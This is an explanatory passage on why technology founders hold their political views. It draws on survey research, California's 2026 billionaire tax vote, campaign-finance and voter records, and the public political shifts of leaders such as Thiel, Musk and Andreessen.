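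The student survey makes it unlikely that founders' whole outlook comes from defending an existing business. It can't show how much comes from the people who enter the industry and how much from their experiences there. Broockman and colleagues say that their research can't definitively establish causation.

### What running a business may do to political views

Later research on small business owners gives more weight to experience. *The Politics of Small Business Owners* (Malhotra, Margalit and Shi, 2025) examines why owners of American businesses with fewer than 500 employees lean to the right. It compares two explanations: that conservative people are more likely to become owners, and that owning a business makes people more conservative. Malhotra also worked on the earlier study.

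In early 2024 the researchers surveyed 701 current and former business owners, whom they found through the records of a federal Covid-19 business loan programme, and compared them with 1,586 people who had never owned a business. They placed everyone on a scale from 0 for a strong Democrat to 1 for a strong Republican.

Owners with employees were 0.18 points closer to the Republican end than non-owners, or 0.10 points after the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and other characteristics. Owners without employees were no more Republican than non-owners. This pattern is easier to explain if dealing with employment rules moves people to the right than if the decisive factor is the independent personality of people who want to work for themselves.

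The researchers looked for other signs that experience mattered:

- People who had taken over an existing business, often from family, were at least as Republican as people who had started one, although they had made less of a deliberate choice to become entrepreneurs.
- Current owners leaned further right than former owners.
- Owners were more willing to take risks and more individualistic than other people, but neither trait predicted which party someone supported once the researchers accounted for policy views and background.
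- In separate data on American doctors, those who appeared to own a practice were 2.5 percentage points more likely to be registered Republicans than similar doctors who didn't.

None of these comparisons is decisive. People who inherit a business may also inherit their parents' politics, and doctors still choose whether to open their own practice. After the researchers adjusted for background, the difference between current and former owners could have been due to chance. Only 0.32% of the people invited answered the survey, below the 16% response rate among founders, although the researchers weighted the replies to match the full list of businesses.

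Malhotra and colleagues identify attitudes to regulation as the main link between owning a business and supporting the right. Once they compared people with similar attitudes to regulation, owners with employees were no longer more Republican than non-owners. But this result could also arise if Republicans learn to dislike regulation partly from their party. The questions about regulation also mixed opinions with personal experience, so the two are hard to separate.

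The owners' own explanations are more direct evidence. When the researchers asked people to say in their own words why they were Republicans, 31% of business owners with employees mentioned regulation or the size of government, compared with about 12% of owners without employees and 13% of people who had never owned a business.

Many technology founders have similar experiences. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, reports that about 40% of start-up executives in one survey said regulations directly influenced their business models and products. Most founders in the 2017 survey also had employees, so they faced the same kind of rules on hiring and firing as other employers.

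Small business owners resemble technology founders on taxes as well. They were much more hostile to regulation than non-owners with similar backgrounds and similar views on other issues, but no more conservative on taxes and redistribution. Running a company may therefore turn people against regulation without changing how much tax they think the rich should pay, which would help explain the founders' unusual combination of views.

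But experience of regulation doesn't determine which party people support. Small business owners with employees leaned Republican, while three-quarters of the founders had backed Clinton. The founders' liberal views on social issues, trade and immigration probably outweighed their dislike of regulation, at least in 2017. Neither team surveyed the same people before and after they hired their first employees, so we can't tell how much of that dislike came from running a company.

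## California's 2026 billionaire tax as a test of support for redistribution

In the 2017 survey, 83% of founders supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, but their answers didn't commit them to paying anything. In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, which would have taken 5% of every billionaire's fortune. The campaign showed how some of the richest technology founders responded when they might actually have to pay a large tax.

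### How the tax would have worked

A health workers' union, SEIU United Healthcare Workers West, proposed the tax to replace federal health funding that California expected to lose. Under the measure's wording in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, anyone living in California on January 1, 2026 with a net worth of at least $1 billion would owe the tax, even if they moved away later that year. The amount would depend on what they owned on December 31, 2026.

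The tax treated a married couple as one person. It applied to the whole fortune, not just the part above $1 billion, but the rate rose gradually from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion. A couple worth $1.05 billion would have paid 2.5%, or about $26 million.

Net worth meant almost everything a person owned anywhere in the world, minus genuine debts. The main exceptions were directly owned real estate, pensions and most retirement accounts. Health care would have received 90% of the revenue, with the rest going to education and food assistance. *Proposition 40* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office's nonpartisan assessment for voters, projected that the tax would raise tens of billions of dollars over several years.

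Shares in a private company have no market price, so the measure had special rules for valuing them. Suppose a founder owns 20% of a private start-up, $30 million of listed shares and a house. The start-up has a book value (assets minus debts in its accounts) of $500 million and makes an average profit of $20 million a year.

1. The standard formula adds 7.5 years of average profit to the book value. This makes the company worth $650 million and the founder's stake $130 million, far too little to owe any tax.
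2. However, the company's value normally can't be lower than in any funding round within two years of the valuation date. If investors have just valued it at $10 billion, the founder's stake counts as $2 billion.
3. The listed shares bring the total to $2.03 billion, and the house doesn't count. The tax is 5% of that, or $101.5 million.

The founder's listed shares would cover less than a third of this. The founder could pay in five annual instalments, with a yearly charge of 7.5% on the unpaid balance. Founders whose bill exceeded the value of all their publicly traded assets could also postpone tax on some of their private shares by signing a contract to pay 5% of whatever value they later took out of those shares. The founder would then owe little or nothing on those shares if the start-up failed, and ten times as much if its value rose tenfold.

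Dual-class shares could make the first bill much larger, because the measure presumed that a founder's share of a private company was at least as large as their share of the votes. If the founder's shares had ten votes each and everyone else's had one, the founder would hold 71% of the votes and owe about $359 million, nearly 18% of their actual fortune. The encyclopedia article *2026 Billionaire Tax Act* attributes this objection to the Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposed the measure. Founders could use an appraisal instead if they proved with clear and convincing evidence that the presumption substantially overstated their stake, which should be possible when extra votes bring no extra profits. The rule didn't apply to listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta.

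### Who paid for the campaigns

Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave about $102 million to Building a Better California, a committee he set up in January 2026. The committee paid for most of the campaign against the billionaire tax (Proposition 40) and for two rival measures, Propositions 41 and 42. Either measure could have cancelled the tax by getting more votes than Proposition 40.

*Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* (Hong, 2026) reported $378.4 million in spending against the tax and $33.5 million for it. Official filings support that ratio only if one counts all three measures. The table uses totals from the state's campaign finance regulator, the FPPC (2026), which cover the largest contributors up to November 18. It also includes Proposition 3, an income tax measure on the same ballot that made permanent a 2012 tax on people who earn more than $371,000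 a year (Jones, 2026, *Billions on the line for schools as voters decide Prop. 3*).

| Measure | Money for | Money against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: keep the tax on high incomes | $79.9 million | No committee large enough to list | Passed |
| 40: tax billionaires' wealth once | $32.4 million | $169.8 million | Failed |
| 41: audit programmes funded by new special taxes | $59.0 million | $33.4 million | Failed |
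| 42: ban new state taxes on personal property | $159.4 million | $33.4 million | Passed |

On Proposition 40 alone, opponents raised about five times as much as supporters. But the union's committee also used its $32.4 million to oppose Propositions 41 and 42, so that money appears in three rows. The fairer comparison across all three measures counts it once and adds about $1 million from a second union committee, which gives $388.2 million for the tax's opponents and $33.4 million for its supporters, or nearly 12 to 1.

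ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reported that Building a Better California raised more than $333 million, but the filings show it gave $376.7 million to the three campaigns. Later contributions might explain the difference, or the filings might include some money twice. The ratio is above ten to one with either figure.

Kiernan (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes* that the rival measures also forced the union to spend most of its available money on gathering signatures, leaving little to answer the opponents' advertising.

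### The result and the ban on wealth taxes

Proposition 40 lost by 52.8% to 47.2% in the count Hong reported. The Associated Press projected on November 13 that Proposition 42 would pass, with the measure ahead by 2.6 points and about 96% of votes counted. California is due to certify the results on December 11.

Proposition 42 amends the state constitution to forbid new state taxes on owning personal property, which is anything other than real estate, including shares, stakes in private companies and intellectual property. The California Secretary of State's official summary, *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*, adds that a new tax can't depend on a status people had before the tax took effect. Proposition 40 did roughly that by using a residency date ten months before the vote.

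The ban also covers wealth taxes that some of Proposition 40's critics might have accepted. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) pointed out in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that many Democratic leaders wanted the rich to pay more but disliked how this tax was written, and now can't propose a better one. The union says it will put a tax on the ballot again in 2028 if patients still need protection, but voters would probably have to change the constitution again before approving a new wealth tax.

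The ban's effect on capital gains taxes is less clear. GrowSF, which supported the measure, says in its guide *Proposition 42* (2026) that income and capital gains taxes are unchanged, while some critics say the ban could cover capital gains taxes. The ban does not prevent a federal wealth tax.

### Leaders who fought, left or stayed

Other funders of the opposition included the venture capitalist John Doerr, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, gave $5 million to a separate committee against the tax, and Ripple gave another $5 million.

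Brin and his Google co-founder, Larry Page, also started cutting ties with California before the vote, and Brin now lists an address in Nevada. The investor Peter Thiel was considering leaving, according to press reports cited by Wallace (2026) in *Sergey Brin’s $102 million helped sink California’s billionaire tax*.

Mark Zuckerberg promised to remain in California for eight years and arranged a share deal with Meta that would let him pay the tax and keep his stake. Some shareholders sued to block the deal, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California rejects billionaire tax after Brin spends $102m to stop it*. Zuckerberg's preparations to pay the tax don't show that he supported it.

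People in the industry gave little money to support the tax. The union provided 98% of the supporting funds, and the individuals listed in the filings gave a total of $586,000. The largest individual donor, at $201,000, was Saikat Chakrabarti, who worked at Stripe in its early years, so people connected with Stripe helped fund both sides.

### Would the tax have lost money?

Opponents argued that the tax would cost the state more than it raised. California relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents, and it would lose that revenue each year from billionaires who left, while the wealth tax would bring in money only once.

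The two sides disagreed about how much income tax was at risk. The academics who co-wrote the measure thought the state collected about $3 billion a year in income tax from billionaires, while the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre, estimated between $3.3 billion and $5.8 billion. Hoover's economists thought the permanent loss of income tax would probably exceed the measure's revenue by almost $25 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the state to lose less than $1 billion a year.

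The conclusion depends mostly on how many people leave and for how long. If the tax raised $40 billion and departures cost $1 billion a year, the losses would equal the revenue after 40 years, ignoring interest. At $4 billion a year, this would take ten years.

Evidence on actual departures is weak. The Ventura County Taxpayers Association's *Ballot Warning* cites a study in which the California Tax Foundation blamed the proposal for nine billionaires' moves and a loss of $2.77 billion a year. That would be nearly as much as the tax's drafters think all of the state's 200 or so billionaires pay in income tax. Both figures can be right only if the nine were exceptionally large taxpayers or the study included other taxes.

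The sponsors replied in the text of the measure that billionaires' wealth had grown by an average of 7% a year since the 1980s, so a one-time 5% tax would take less than they usually gain in a year. They also argued that billionaires avoid income tax on much of this growth because they rarely need to sell assets. The fixed residency date partly addressed the threat of departures, since people who left after it would still owe the wealth tax. But they could still leave, and California would then lose their future income tax.

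A technology leader could oppose Proposition 40 and still want the rich to pay more. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed the state tax but supported a national tax on billionaires. Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association, which also opposed the proposition, worried about how the state would divide the money and about billionaires leaving California.

### Does this contradict the founder survey?

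The founders' survey answers may not predict how they act when they would have to pay a higher tax themselves. Brin's spending is consistent with this, since he had spent nothing on California elections for more than 15 years before the tax became likely, according to *Silicon Valley Donors Poured $194M Into California Politics* (Hase, 2026). His $102 million contribution was also small compared with what was at stake. A 5% tax on a fortune of about $2 billion would come to the same amount, so anyone much richer than that would save money by spending as much as he did to defeat it.

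The campaign shows that some very rich founders will spend heavily to avoid a wealth tax, but not that the 2017 survey respondents were insincere. The respondents were anonymous, and there is no evidence that Brin or the other big donors were among them or ever shared their views on taxes.

The difference between billionaires and ordinary founders is a better explanation, because Proposition 40 would have taxed about 200 to 250 people and the typical founder in the survey would have owed nothing. Nobody has published figures on how founders voted. Santa Clara County, at the center of Silicon Valley, rejected the tax while San Francisco supported it, but founders are a small minority of voters in both places.

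The kind of tax matters too. The survey asked only about income taxes, and a wealth tax might force some founders to sell part of their company to pay it. Voters also treated the two taxes differently, approving Proposition 3 but rejecting Proposition 40 (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026, *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*).

The big technology donors also seem to have treated the two taxes differently. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars against the wealth tax, but no committee opposing the income tax raised the $1 million needed to appear in the regulator's lists. This is consistent with the survey, but it's not strong evidence that billionaires support income taxes, because Proposition 3 only continued a tax they were already paying and would cost most of them far less than 5% of their wealth.

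Finally, some leaders' views may have changed after 2017. Brin gave $39,200 to Steve Hilton, the Republican candidate for governor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Brin Now Bets on Republican to Govern California*. But he also compared the billionaire tax to the Soviet socialism his family left when he was a child, which could reflect a much older conviction. The California Democratic Party supported the tax while San Francisco's Democrats voted 17 to 4 against it, so opposing it was not in itself a move to the right. Without a record of what these donors thought about wealth taxes in 2017, the campaign can't show whether they changed their minds or faced such a tax for the first time.

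## What donation and voter records show

Federal donation records go back decades, so they show how people gave before and after some famous technology leaders turned to Trump. In 2024, donations from the richest people in technology and finance moved sharply towards Republicans. Technology employees still gave mostly to Democrats, and Silicon Valley's vote shifted right no more than the rest of California's did.

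### What the records contain and leave out

Candidates, parties and super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), usually with each person's employer and occupation. The law limits gifts to candidates and parties but not to super PACs. In 2024 Marc Andreessen gave $844,600 to Trump's campaign and the Republican Party, the legal maximum, and another $2.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley's Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (2024). His business partner, Ben Horowitz, also gave the super PAC $2.5 million.

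OpenSecrets, a nonpartisan research group, adds up these donations by employer and industry. Its employer totals include gifts from a company's owners and from the immediate families of owners and workers (Fox Business, *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris*), so they are only a rough guide to employees' views.

Records of individual donations miss small gifts, money that passes through undisclosed non-profits, and what people give through a company. In *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted*, Brice and Rapp (2024) added up individual donations made since 2020 by dozens of well-known technology figures. Mark Zuckerberg was absent because he had given only through Facebook's roughly nonpartisan political action committee.

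Zuckerberg later gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund (Riccardi, 2025, *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*). Inauguration funds are separate from campaigns, so a count of campaign donations leaves this gift out too. It would also omit the money that at least ten billionaires or their family foundations gave towards Trump's White House ballroom (The Washington Post, 2025, *How billionaires took over American politics*). These omissions matter because a leader who wants to please a president after an election may well choose this kind of gift.

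Federal records don't cover state campaigns, so they omit Sergey Brin's spending on California's tax measures. Counting donations by party can also hide what donors want, because it treats all support for Democrats as support for the left. CalMatters' *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to the Capitol* (2026) reports that technology-backed groups spent tens of millions of dollars in California's 2026 elections helping some Democrats against more progressive opponents.

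### Why donors and dollars can point in opposite directions

A party's donor share is its percentage of all donors, and its dollar share is its percentage of all the money donated. Suppose that of 1,000 donors in an industry, 800 give $1,000 each to Democrats, 199 give $1,000 each to Republicans, and one gives $250 million to Republicans.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Democratic share |
|---|---|---|---|
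| Donors | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Dollars | $800,000 | $250,199,000 | 0.3% |
| Dollars without the largest donor | $800,000 | $199,000 | 80% |

Suppose the largest donor gave $1,000 to Democrats at the previous election and everyone else gave the same as now. Between the two elections, the Democrats' share of donors would fall from 80.1% to 80%, while their share of dollars would fall from 80.1% to 0.3%. The industry's money would have moved right because one donor changed sides.

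Actual donations are almost as lopsided. The Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in* used OpenSecrets data from May 2024 on the communications and electronics sector, which includes technology companies. People in the sector had given $25.8 million to presidential candidates and the groups supporting them, with 71.7% going to Democrats. Elon Musk gave $294 million to Republicans over the whole 2024 election cycle. Adding his money to the sector's total would cut the Democratic share to about 6%. The two figures cover different periods and different races, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that an industry's dollar share may be a poor measure of the politics of most people in it.

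### The richest technology figures

The Washington Post studied federal donations by the 100 wealthiest Americans since 2000. Its reporters identified them from *Forbes* lists for most years and looked for them among the top 1,000 donors in each election, counting married couples together. Between 2000 and 2010, the 100 wealthiest together gave an average of $21 million per election. In 2024 they gave more than $1 billion, about 7.5% of the cost of the federal elections, and over 80% of their donations went to Republicans or conservative groups.

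The 100 wealthiest include people who made their money in oil, property and other industries, so this isn't a measure of the technology industry's politics. The Washington Post also looked at billionaires whose fortunes came from technology or finance. They gave about $186 million more to Democrats than to Republicans in 2020 and about $509 million more to Republicans in 2024, a swing of roughly $695 million.

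Musk alone can't account for this. Even if the $509 million includes his $294 million, which the article doesn't make clear, the other billionaires still favoured Republicans by about $215 million, having favoured Democrats four years earlier. If his money is not included, the full swing was even bigger. The figures combine technology with finance, so they can't show how much of the change came from software billionaires and how much from hedge fund managers.

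The ranking of technology's biggest donors changed late in the 2024 campaign. In records available on September 20, 2024, Brice and Rapp found that the largest donors among the people they charted were two Democrats, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had each given more than $55 million since 2020. Peter Thiel, Andreessen and Horowitz came next, all leaning Republican. Musk's known total was more than $75 million by the end of October, but his final total was nearly four times that, so anyone who relied on the filings available before the election would have badly underestimated the shift.

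Published totals for Musk's 2026 donations also vary, mainly because they stop at different dates. *Money usually wins elections* (Lake, 2026) reports the earliest total, from the progressive advocacy group Americans for Tax Fairness, along with a later count. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) uses filings up to October 14. *‘I’ve done enough’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the New York Times' count of federal and state filings, and *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's count after the election.

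| Money given up to | Musk's total for 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Almost $71 million | Lake |
| End of June | At least $90 million | Lake |
| October 14 | $445.6 million | Mesa |
| Start of November | $474 million | Stanciuc |
| Election day | $486 million | Political Wire |

The last figure is the best available. Bloomberg found that Musk gave another $41 million in the final days of the campaign, which brings the October 14 total to almost exactly $486 million. It also reported that he gave nearly $200 million more than in 2024, which is consistent with the Post's figure of $294 million for that year. Musk had said in May 2025 that he would spend much less on politics. Most of the money came after June 2026, including more than $276 million between July and mid-October, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026).

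Even these totals depend on what counts as a personal donation. The $445.6 million includes money from United States of America Inc., a non-profit that Musk controls, and leaves out gifts to groups that don't report to the FEC.

Other very rich donors also favoured Republicans in 2026. Americans for Tax Fairness found that the 50 billionaire families who spent the most had given over $433 million by March 1, 79% of it to Republicans. Without Musk, the Republican share would still have been about three-quarters. The group's figure for 2024 was 70%, but it covered 100 families and the whole election cycle, so the difference doesn't establish a further move to the right. The 2026 list also includes donors from outside technology, such as the Wall Street financier Jeff Yass, who was the second-largest donor, and George Soros's family, which gave Democrats about $103 million.

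Brunet (2026), in *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors*, found that since the Supreme Court's Citizens United ruling in 2010, the top 40 midterm donors have given more money, favoured Republicans more and become less transparent. Cryptocurrency interests have risen quickly, while labour unions have dropped off the list. Part of the rightward shift among the biggest donors therefore comes from new donors replacing old ones.

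### Venture capitalists

The evidence on venture capitalists is thinner because it consists mostly of lists of famous donors. Brice and Rapp found that Andreessen and Horowitz leaned Republican, while investors at two other leading firms, Sequoia Capital and Khosla Ventures, gave to opposing sides. Shaun Maguire of Sequoia, who announced a $300,000 donation to Trump's campaign, told Fortune (2024) that he had lost a lot of friends over it, which suggests his choice was unusual among people he knew.

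The news site Semafor expected most of the Republican money from Silicon Valley in 2024 to come from a small number of very wealthy people. This fits what happened, but the politics of a dozen partners are not a reliable guide to those of nearly 3,000 venture firms.

Counts for 2026 are also harder to interpret because firms, not just individuals, have given money. Andreessen Horowitz gave political committees at least $115.5 million in the 2026 cycle, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. A firm's donations show what its leaders want from government, but not how many of its partners or employees agree.

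### Employees

Democrats received about 80% of donations from the communications and electronics sector in the 2024 election cycle, and the share was similar at Google and Microsoft, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025). In the 2010 cycle, the sector's Democratic share was 65%, according to the Benton Institute's *Big Money From Communications/Electronics Sector*.

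According to the notes in OpenSecrets' *Interest Groups*, its party percentages count only gifts to candidates and parties. They leave out gifts to super PACs and other outside groups, which received most of the very large donations. This probably explains how Democrats could have received 80% of the sector's money in a year when Musk gave Republicans $294 million. If the Journal used these percentages, as its name for the sector suggests, the 80% is a reasonable guide to people who give ordinary amounts, but not to where all the money went.

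Gifts to the 2024 presidential candidates were even more one-sided. ThePrint, citing OpenSecrets figures, reported that partway through the campaign Meta's employees and their families had given $835,000 to Kamala Harris and $25,000 to Trump, a 97% share for Harris. Her share was about 93% at Microsoft and 90% at Amazon, and at Alphabet she received nearly 40 times as much as Trump. Legal limits on gifts to candidates stop one rich person from dominating these totals.

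Jones (2024), in *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics*, found that even at Musk's companies Tesla, SpaceX and X, workers had given overwhelmingly to Democrats, mostly in small amounts. In 2020, before Musk's turn to Trump, SpaceX employees gave seven times as much to Democrats as to Republicans, and Tesla employees gave nine times as much.

Donation records show some signs of a small move to the right. *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right* (Pardes and Burke, 2022) reports that 15% of political money from employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to conservatives in the 2022 midterms, more than in either of the two previous elections. The Journal's figure of about 20% for Republicans in 2024 may not reflect a further shift, because it covers different companies and probably includes company committees, which often give to both parties.

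Public records may understate support for Trump, since an engineer whose colleagues are mostly Democrats may not want to appear in a searchable database as a Republican donor. David Sacks, the investor who hosted a San Francisco fundraiser for Trump in June 2024, said there was a lot of "preference falsification" in Silicon Valley, meaning that people hide their real views. After Trump won, Harris supporters may have worried about being listed as Democratic donors, but the 2024 donations were already in the records.

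### The local vote

Votes are secret, so social pressure should affect them less. In 2024, Santa Clara County, which covers most of Silicon Valley, voted for Harris over Trump by 68% to 28%. It had moved 8 points towards Trump since 2020, the same as California. If technology workers had secretly moved right much more than other people, the county would probably have moved further than the state, unless its other residents moved less.

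The county's vote is not a reliable measure of technology workers' politics, because many residents don't work in technology and many who do can't vote. But the director of the county's Republican Party, who had reason to advertise new recruits, told Riccardi that few of the party's new members came from the technology industry.

### Founders' party registration

For ordinary founders, voter registration is more useful than donations, because many people who never give money still register with a party. Kovács and Sels studied American companies started between 2015 and 2023 by at least two founders. They could identify about 30% of the founders with confidence in voter files from July 2023. They kept only the companies whose founders were all registered Democrats or Republicans, which left 1,125.

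In this sample of founders of companies in Crunchbase, 68% were Democrats and 32% were Republicans. By contrast, earlier research cited by Kovács and Sels suggests that about 60% of all American entrepreneurs who belong to one of the two parties are Republicans, aUS-wide group that includes owners of restaurants and building firms.

In the 2017 founder survey, Democrats made up about 81% of those who identified with either party. The survey and the later study aren't comparable enough to show that founders moved right between the two. The survey recorded which party people said they identified with and drew on a 2013 list, while the later study used official registration and covered mostly newer companies. Neither figure includes independents, and the later one also excludes people who started a company alone.

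Registration records show that founders team up with members of their own party more often than chance would predict. If founders paired up at random, about 44% of two-person teams would have a Democrat and a Republican (2 × 0.68 × 0.32). Only 285 of the 1,125 teams, or 25%, were mixed. Another 613 were entirely Democratic and 227 were entirely Republican, about twice the number of all-Republican teams expected from random pairing.

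Among the Republican founders, 61% had only Republican co-founders, even though Republicans were a minority in the industry. Politically mixed teams were more likely to shut down. Kovács and Sels can't show that political disagreement was the cause. But if mixed companies keep closing more often, the surviving ones will become more politically uniform even if no founder changes party.

### Executives as a whole moved left

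*The Political Transformation of Corporate America, 2001–2022* (Steel, 2025), the broadest study of business leaders' donations, matched 97,469 directors and executives of large American companies to their political contributions. On average, they moved left, from modestly conservative in 2001 to about the centre in 2022, whereas news reports describe a shift to the right.

Steel measured ideology with a method by the political scientist Adam Bonica that places donors and candidates on a single scale based on who gave to whom. The method assumes that people mostly give to candidates whose views are close to their own, so candidates who share many donors end up near each other, and donors end up near the candidates they support. Negative scores are liberal and positive scores are conservative. In 2021 and 2022, a typical liberal chief executive scored −0.88 and a typical conservative one scored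 1.08.

The scores are more precise than a count by party, because a gift to a left-wing Democrat moves a donor further left than a gift to a conservative Democrat. They also predict donors' answers to survey questions about policy. But they have three weaknesses that matter here:

- They exist only for donors. In an average year Steel could match about 40% of executives and directors to donations, and the rest may be more moderate.
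- Some people give for access. Someone who splits their money between a liberal and a conservative gets a score near the centre, whether they are a moderate or are courting both sides.
- One scale can't represent most founders' combination of views. A founder who stops funding progressives because of their position on regulation will seem to move right, even if the founder still wants higher taxes on the rich.

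The average score in the study moved left, from 0.29 to −0.05. About half of the people studied were conservatives in 2001. By 2022, 35% were conservatives, 45% were liberals and 20% were moderates. Technology was among the industries that moved considerably to the left. Chief executives remained the most conservative group, and most of them were still conservative in 2022.

To find out whether individuals had changed, Steel used a version of the scores that can vary from one election to the next. Average ideology moved 0.36 points to the left by this measure. Steel estimated that it would have moved 0.05 points if the same people had been in charge in 2022 as in 2001. The other 0.31 points, or 86% of the change, came from different people taking over. Steel separately calculated that about a third of the leftward shift came from changes in which companies were among the country's 4,000 largest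 by revenue.

Steel's data also show that chief executives were more conservative than lower-ranking managers, but individuals didn't move noticeably to the right when they were promoted. Conservatives seem to have been more likely to reach the top. This is some evidence against the idea that power or seniority generally makes people more conservative, although being promoted inside a large company is a different experience from running one's own business and hiring a first employee.

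In a later article, Steel extended the analysis through 2024 and found that corporate leaders' move to the left had levelled off but not reversed. The largest donors did not share in that move. The average dollar went to recipients on the right throughout the period, and from around 2012 it leaned further right than at the start of the century.

None of this rules out a real change among famous technology leaders, because they are too few to noticeably affect Steel's averages. If fifty people moved from the typical liberal chief executive's position to the typical conservative one's, the average for 97,469 people would change by only about 0.001 points. A study of the 4,000 largest companies would also miss most of the founders in the 2017 survey, whose companies typically had about 100 employees. But Steel's results do contradict the idea that American business leaders in general moved to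 the right along with Musk and Andreessen.

### Did people change their minds?

A group can seem to move right because its members change their minds (conversion), because they court whoever holds power (accommodation), or because different people join or become prominent (composition). Donation records are best for detecting changes in one person's behaviour, which are necessary for conversion but don't prove it.

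Such changes were rare among Silicon Valley's ordinary donors. The Los Angeles Times found that only about 3% of people there who gave to a Democratic presidential nominee in 2016 or 2020 gave to Trump in the following election. The count stopped in May 2024, two months before Musk and Andreessen endorsed Trump, and it does not capture any former Democratic donors who voted for Trump without giving him money.

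Party registration shows a similar pattern among founders. Kovács and Sels found that about 8% of the founders in their data had switched between the two main parties since 2015, which is within the normal range for Americans. They don't report how many switched in each direction, and their records end in 2023.

Several of the best-known Trump supporters changed sides. Andreessen, Sacks and Maguire all backed Hillary Clinton in 2016, according to Fortune. Doug Leone, another investor who endorsed Trump, was a long-time Republican donor. Andreessen and Sacks had also supported the Republican candidate, Mitt Romney, in 2012, according to The New York Review of Books (2024), so they look more like Republicans who left the party when Trump first ran and later came back. A record that started in 2016 would make them look like lifelong Democrats who had converted.

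The timing of donations can help identify accommodation. Musk and Andreessen gave to Trump's side before the 2024 election, when he might have lost, so they weren't simply adjusting to a president already in office. They could still have been betting on policies that would help their companies. Zuckerberg's case fits accommodation better because he made no personal campaign donations in Brice and Rapp's data, then gave to the inauguration after Trump had won. But someone who sincerely came to support Trump and disliked campaign politics could have done the same.

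The effect of changes in who gives and how much is hardest to assess for the richest donors, because the published totals don't follow the same people over time. Some of the $695 million swing among technology and finance billionaires must come from people who gave to Republicans for the first time or gave them much more than before. Some could also come from Democratic donors who gave less in 2024 than in 2020. To separate these donors from people who switched parties, researchers would need to list every billionaire's donations in both years and calculate how much of the change came from each group.

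## How prominent leaders changed sides, 2016 to 2026

Donation totals don't show every change in a leader's position, but most of the famous leaders' political moves were public and can be dated. One of these leaders supported Trump in 2016. Most of the others came to support him in 2024 or after he had won, and several distanced themselves within about two weeks of the Republicans' defeat in November 2026.

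### Peter Thiel and the opposition of 2017

Peter Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir and was an early investor in Facebook. In 2016 he was almost alone among famous technology figures in backing Trump, and he spoke at the Republican convention that July. A week earlier, about 145 people from the industry had published an open letter warning that Trump would be a disaster for innovation. After the election, Thiel joined Trump's transition team and helped arrange a meeting between Trump and technology chief executives.

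Thiel had not changed sides. He helped found a conservative student newspaper at Stanford in 1987 and funded a super PAC for the libertarian Republican Ron Paul in 2012.

Many of the other leaders opposed Trump's January 2017 ban on people from seven mainly Muslim countries entering the United States. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin joined a protest at San Francisco airport, and nearly 100 technology companies supported a legal challenge to the ban. Elon Musk stayed on Trump's business advisory councils despite criticism, then resigned in June 2017 when Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement.

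This opposition is not much better evidence of conviction than the later support. Technology companies employed many immigrants, and most of their American staff disliked Trump, so a chief executive who criticised the ban was also pleasing the workforce. Lee (2026), in *The ‘Tech Left’ Stirs, But It’s Different This Time*, says the anger of those years started with the rank and file and spread to some top executives.

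### The summer of 2024

David Sacks, an investor who had worked with Thiel at PayPal, said in January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, that Trump was no longer fit to be a national candidate. On June 6, 2024, Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home.

The best-known endorsements came within four days in July 2024. On July 13 a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and Musk endorsed Trump within about an hour. On July 15 Sacks spoke at the Republican convention, and Trump chose J.D. Vance as his running mate. Vance had once worked for Thiel, who had also financed his Senate campaign. On July 16 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz said on their podcast that they would support Trump.

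Joe Biden was still the Democratic candidate that week and was behind in the polls, so the endorsers were backing the favourite.

Other investors organised against them. VCs for Kamala launched on July 31, ten days after Biden withdrew, with more than 100 signatories, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla. They described themselves in their pledge as pro-business and in favour of technological progress, so they were disputing the idea that people with those priorities had to vote for Trump.

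Horowitz, who had endorsed Trump in July 2024, told his staff that October that he would give money to Kamala Harris's campaign because she was an old friend. He had already given to a pro-Trump super PAC, and he said the firm's view of the two parties' technology policies had not changed.

### The inauguration and jobs in government

Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google had prominent places at Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025. Lee described the executives lined up behind the president, at an event they had helped pay for, as a declaration that Silicon Valley's resistance was dead. Only Musk had endorsed Trump, while the other three had waited until he won to show support.

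Musk and Sacks also took government roles. Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House team that cut federal staff, grants and contracts. He was a special government employee, a temporary status that lets people keep their private businesses and normally limits them to 130 days' work a year.

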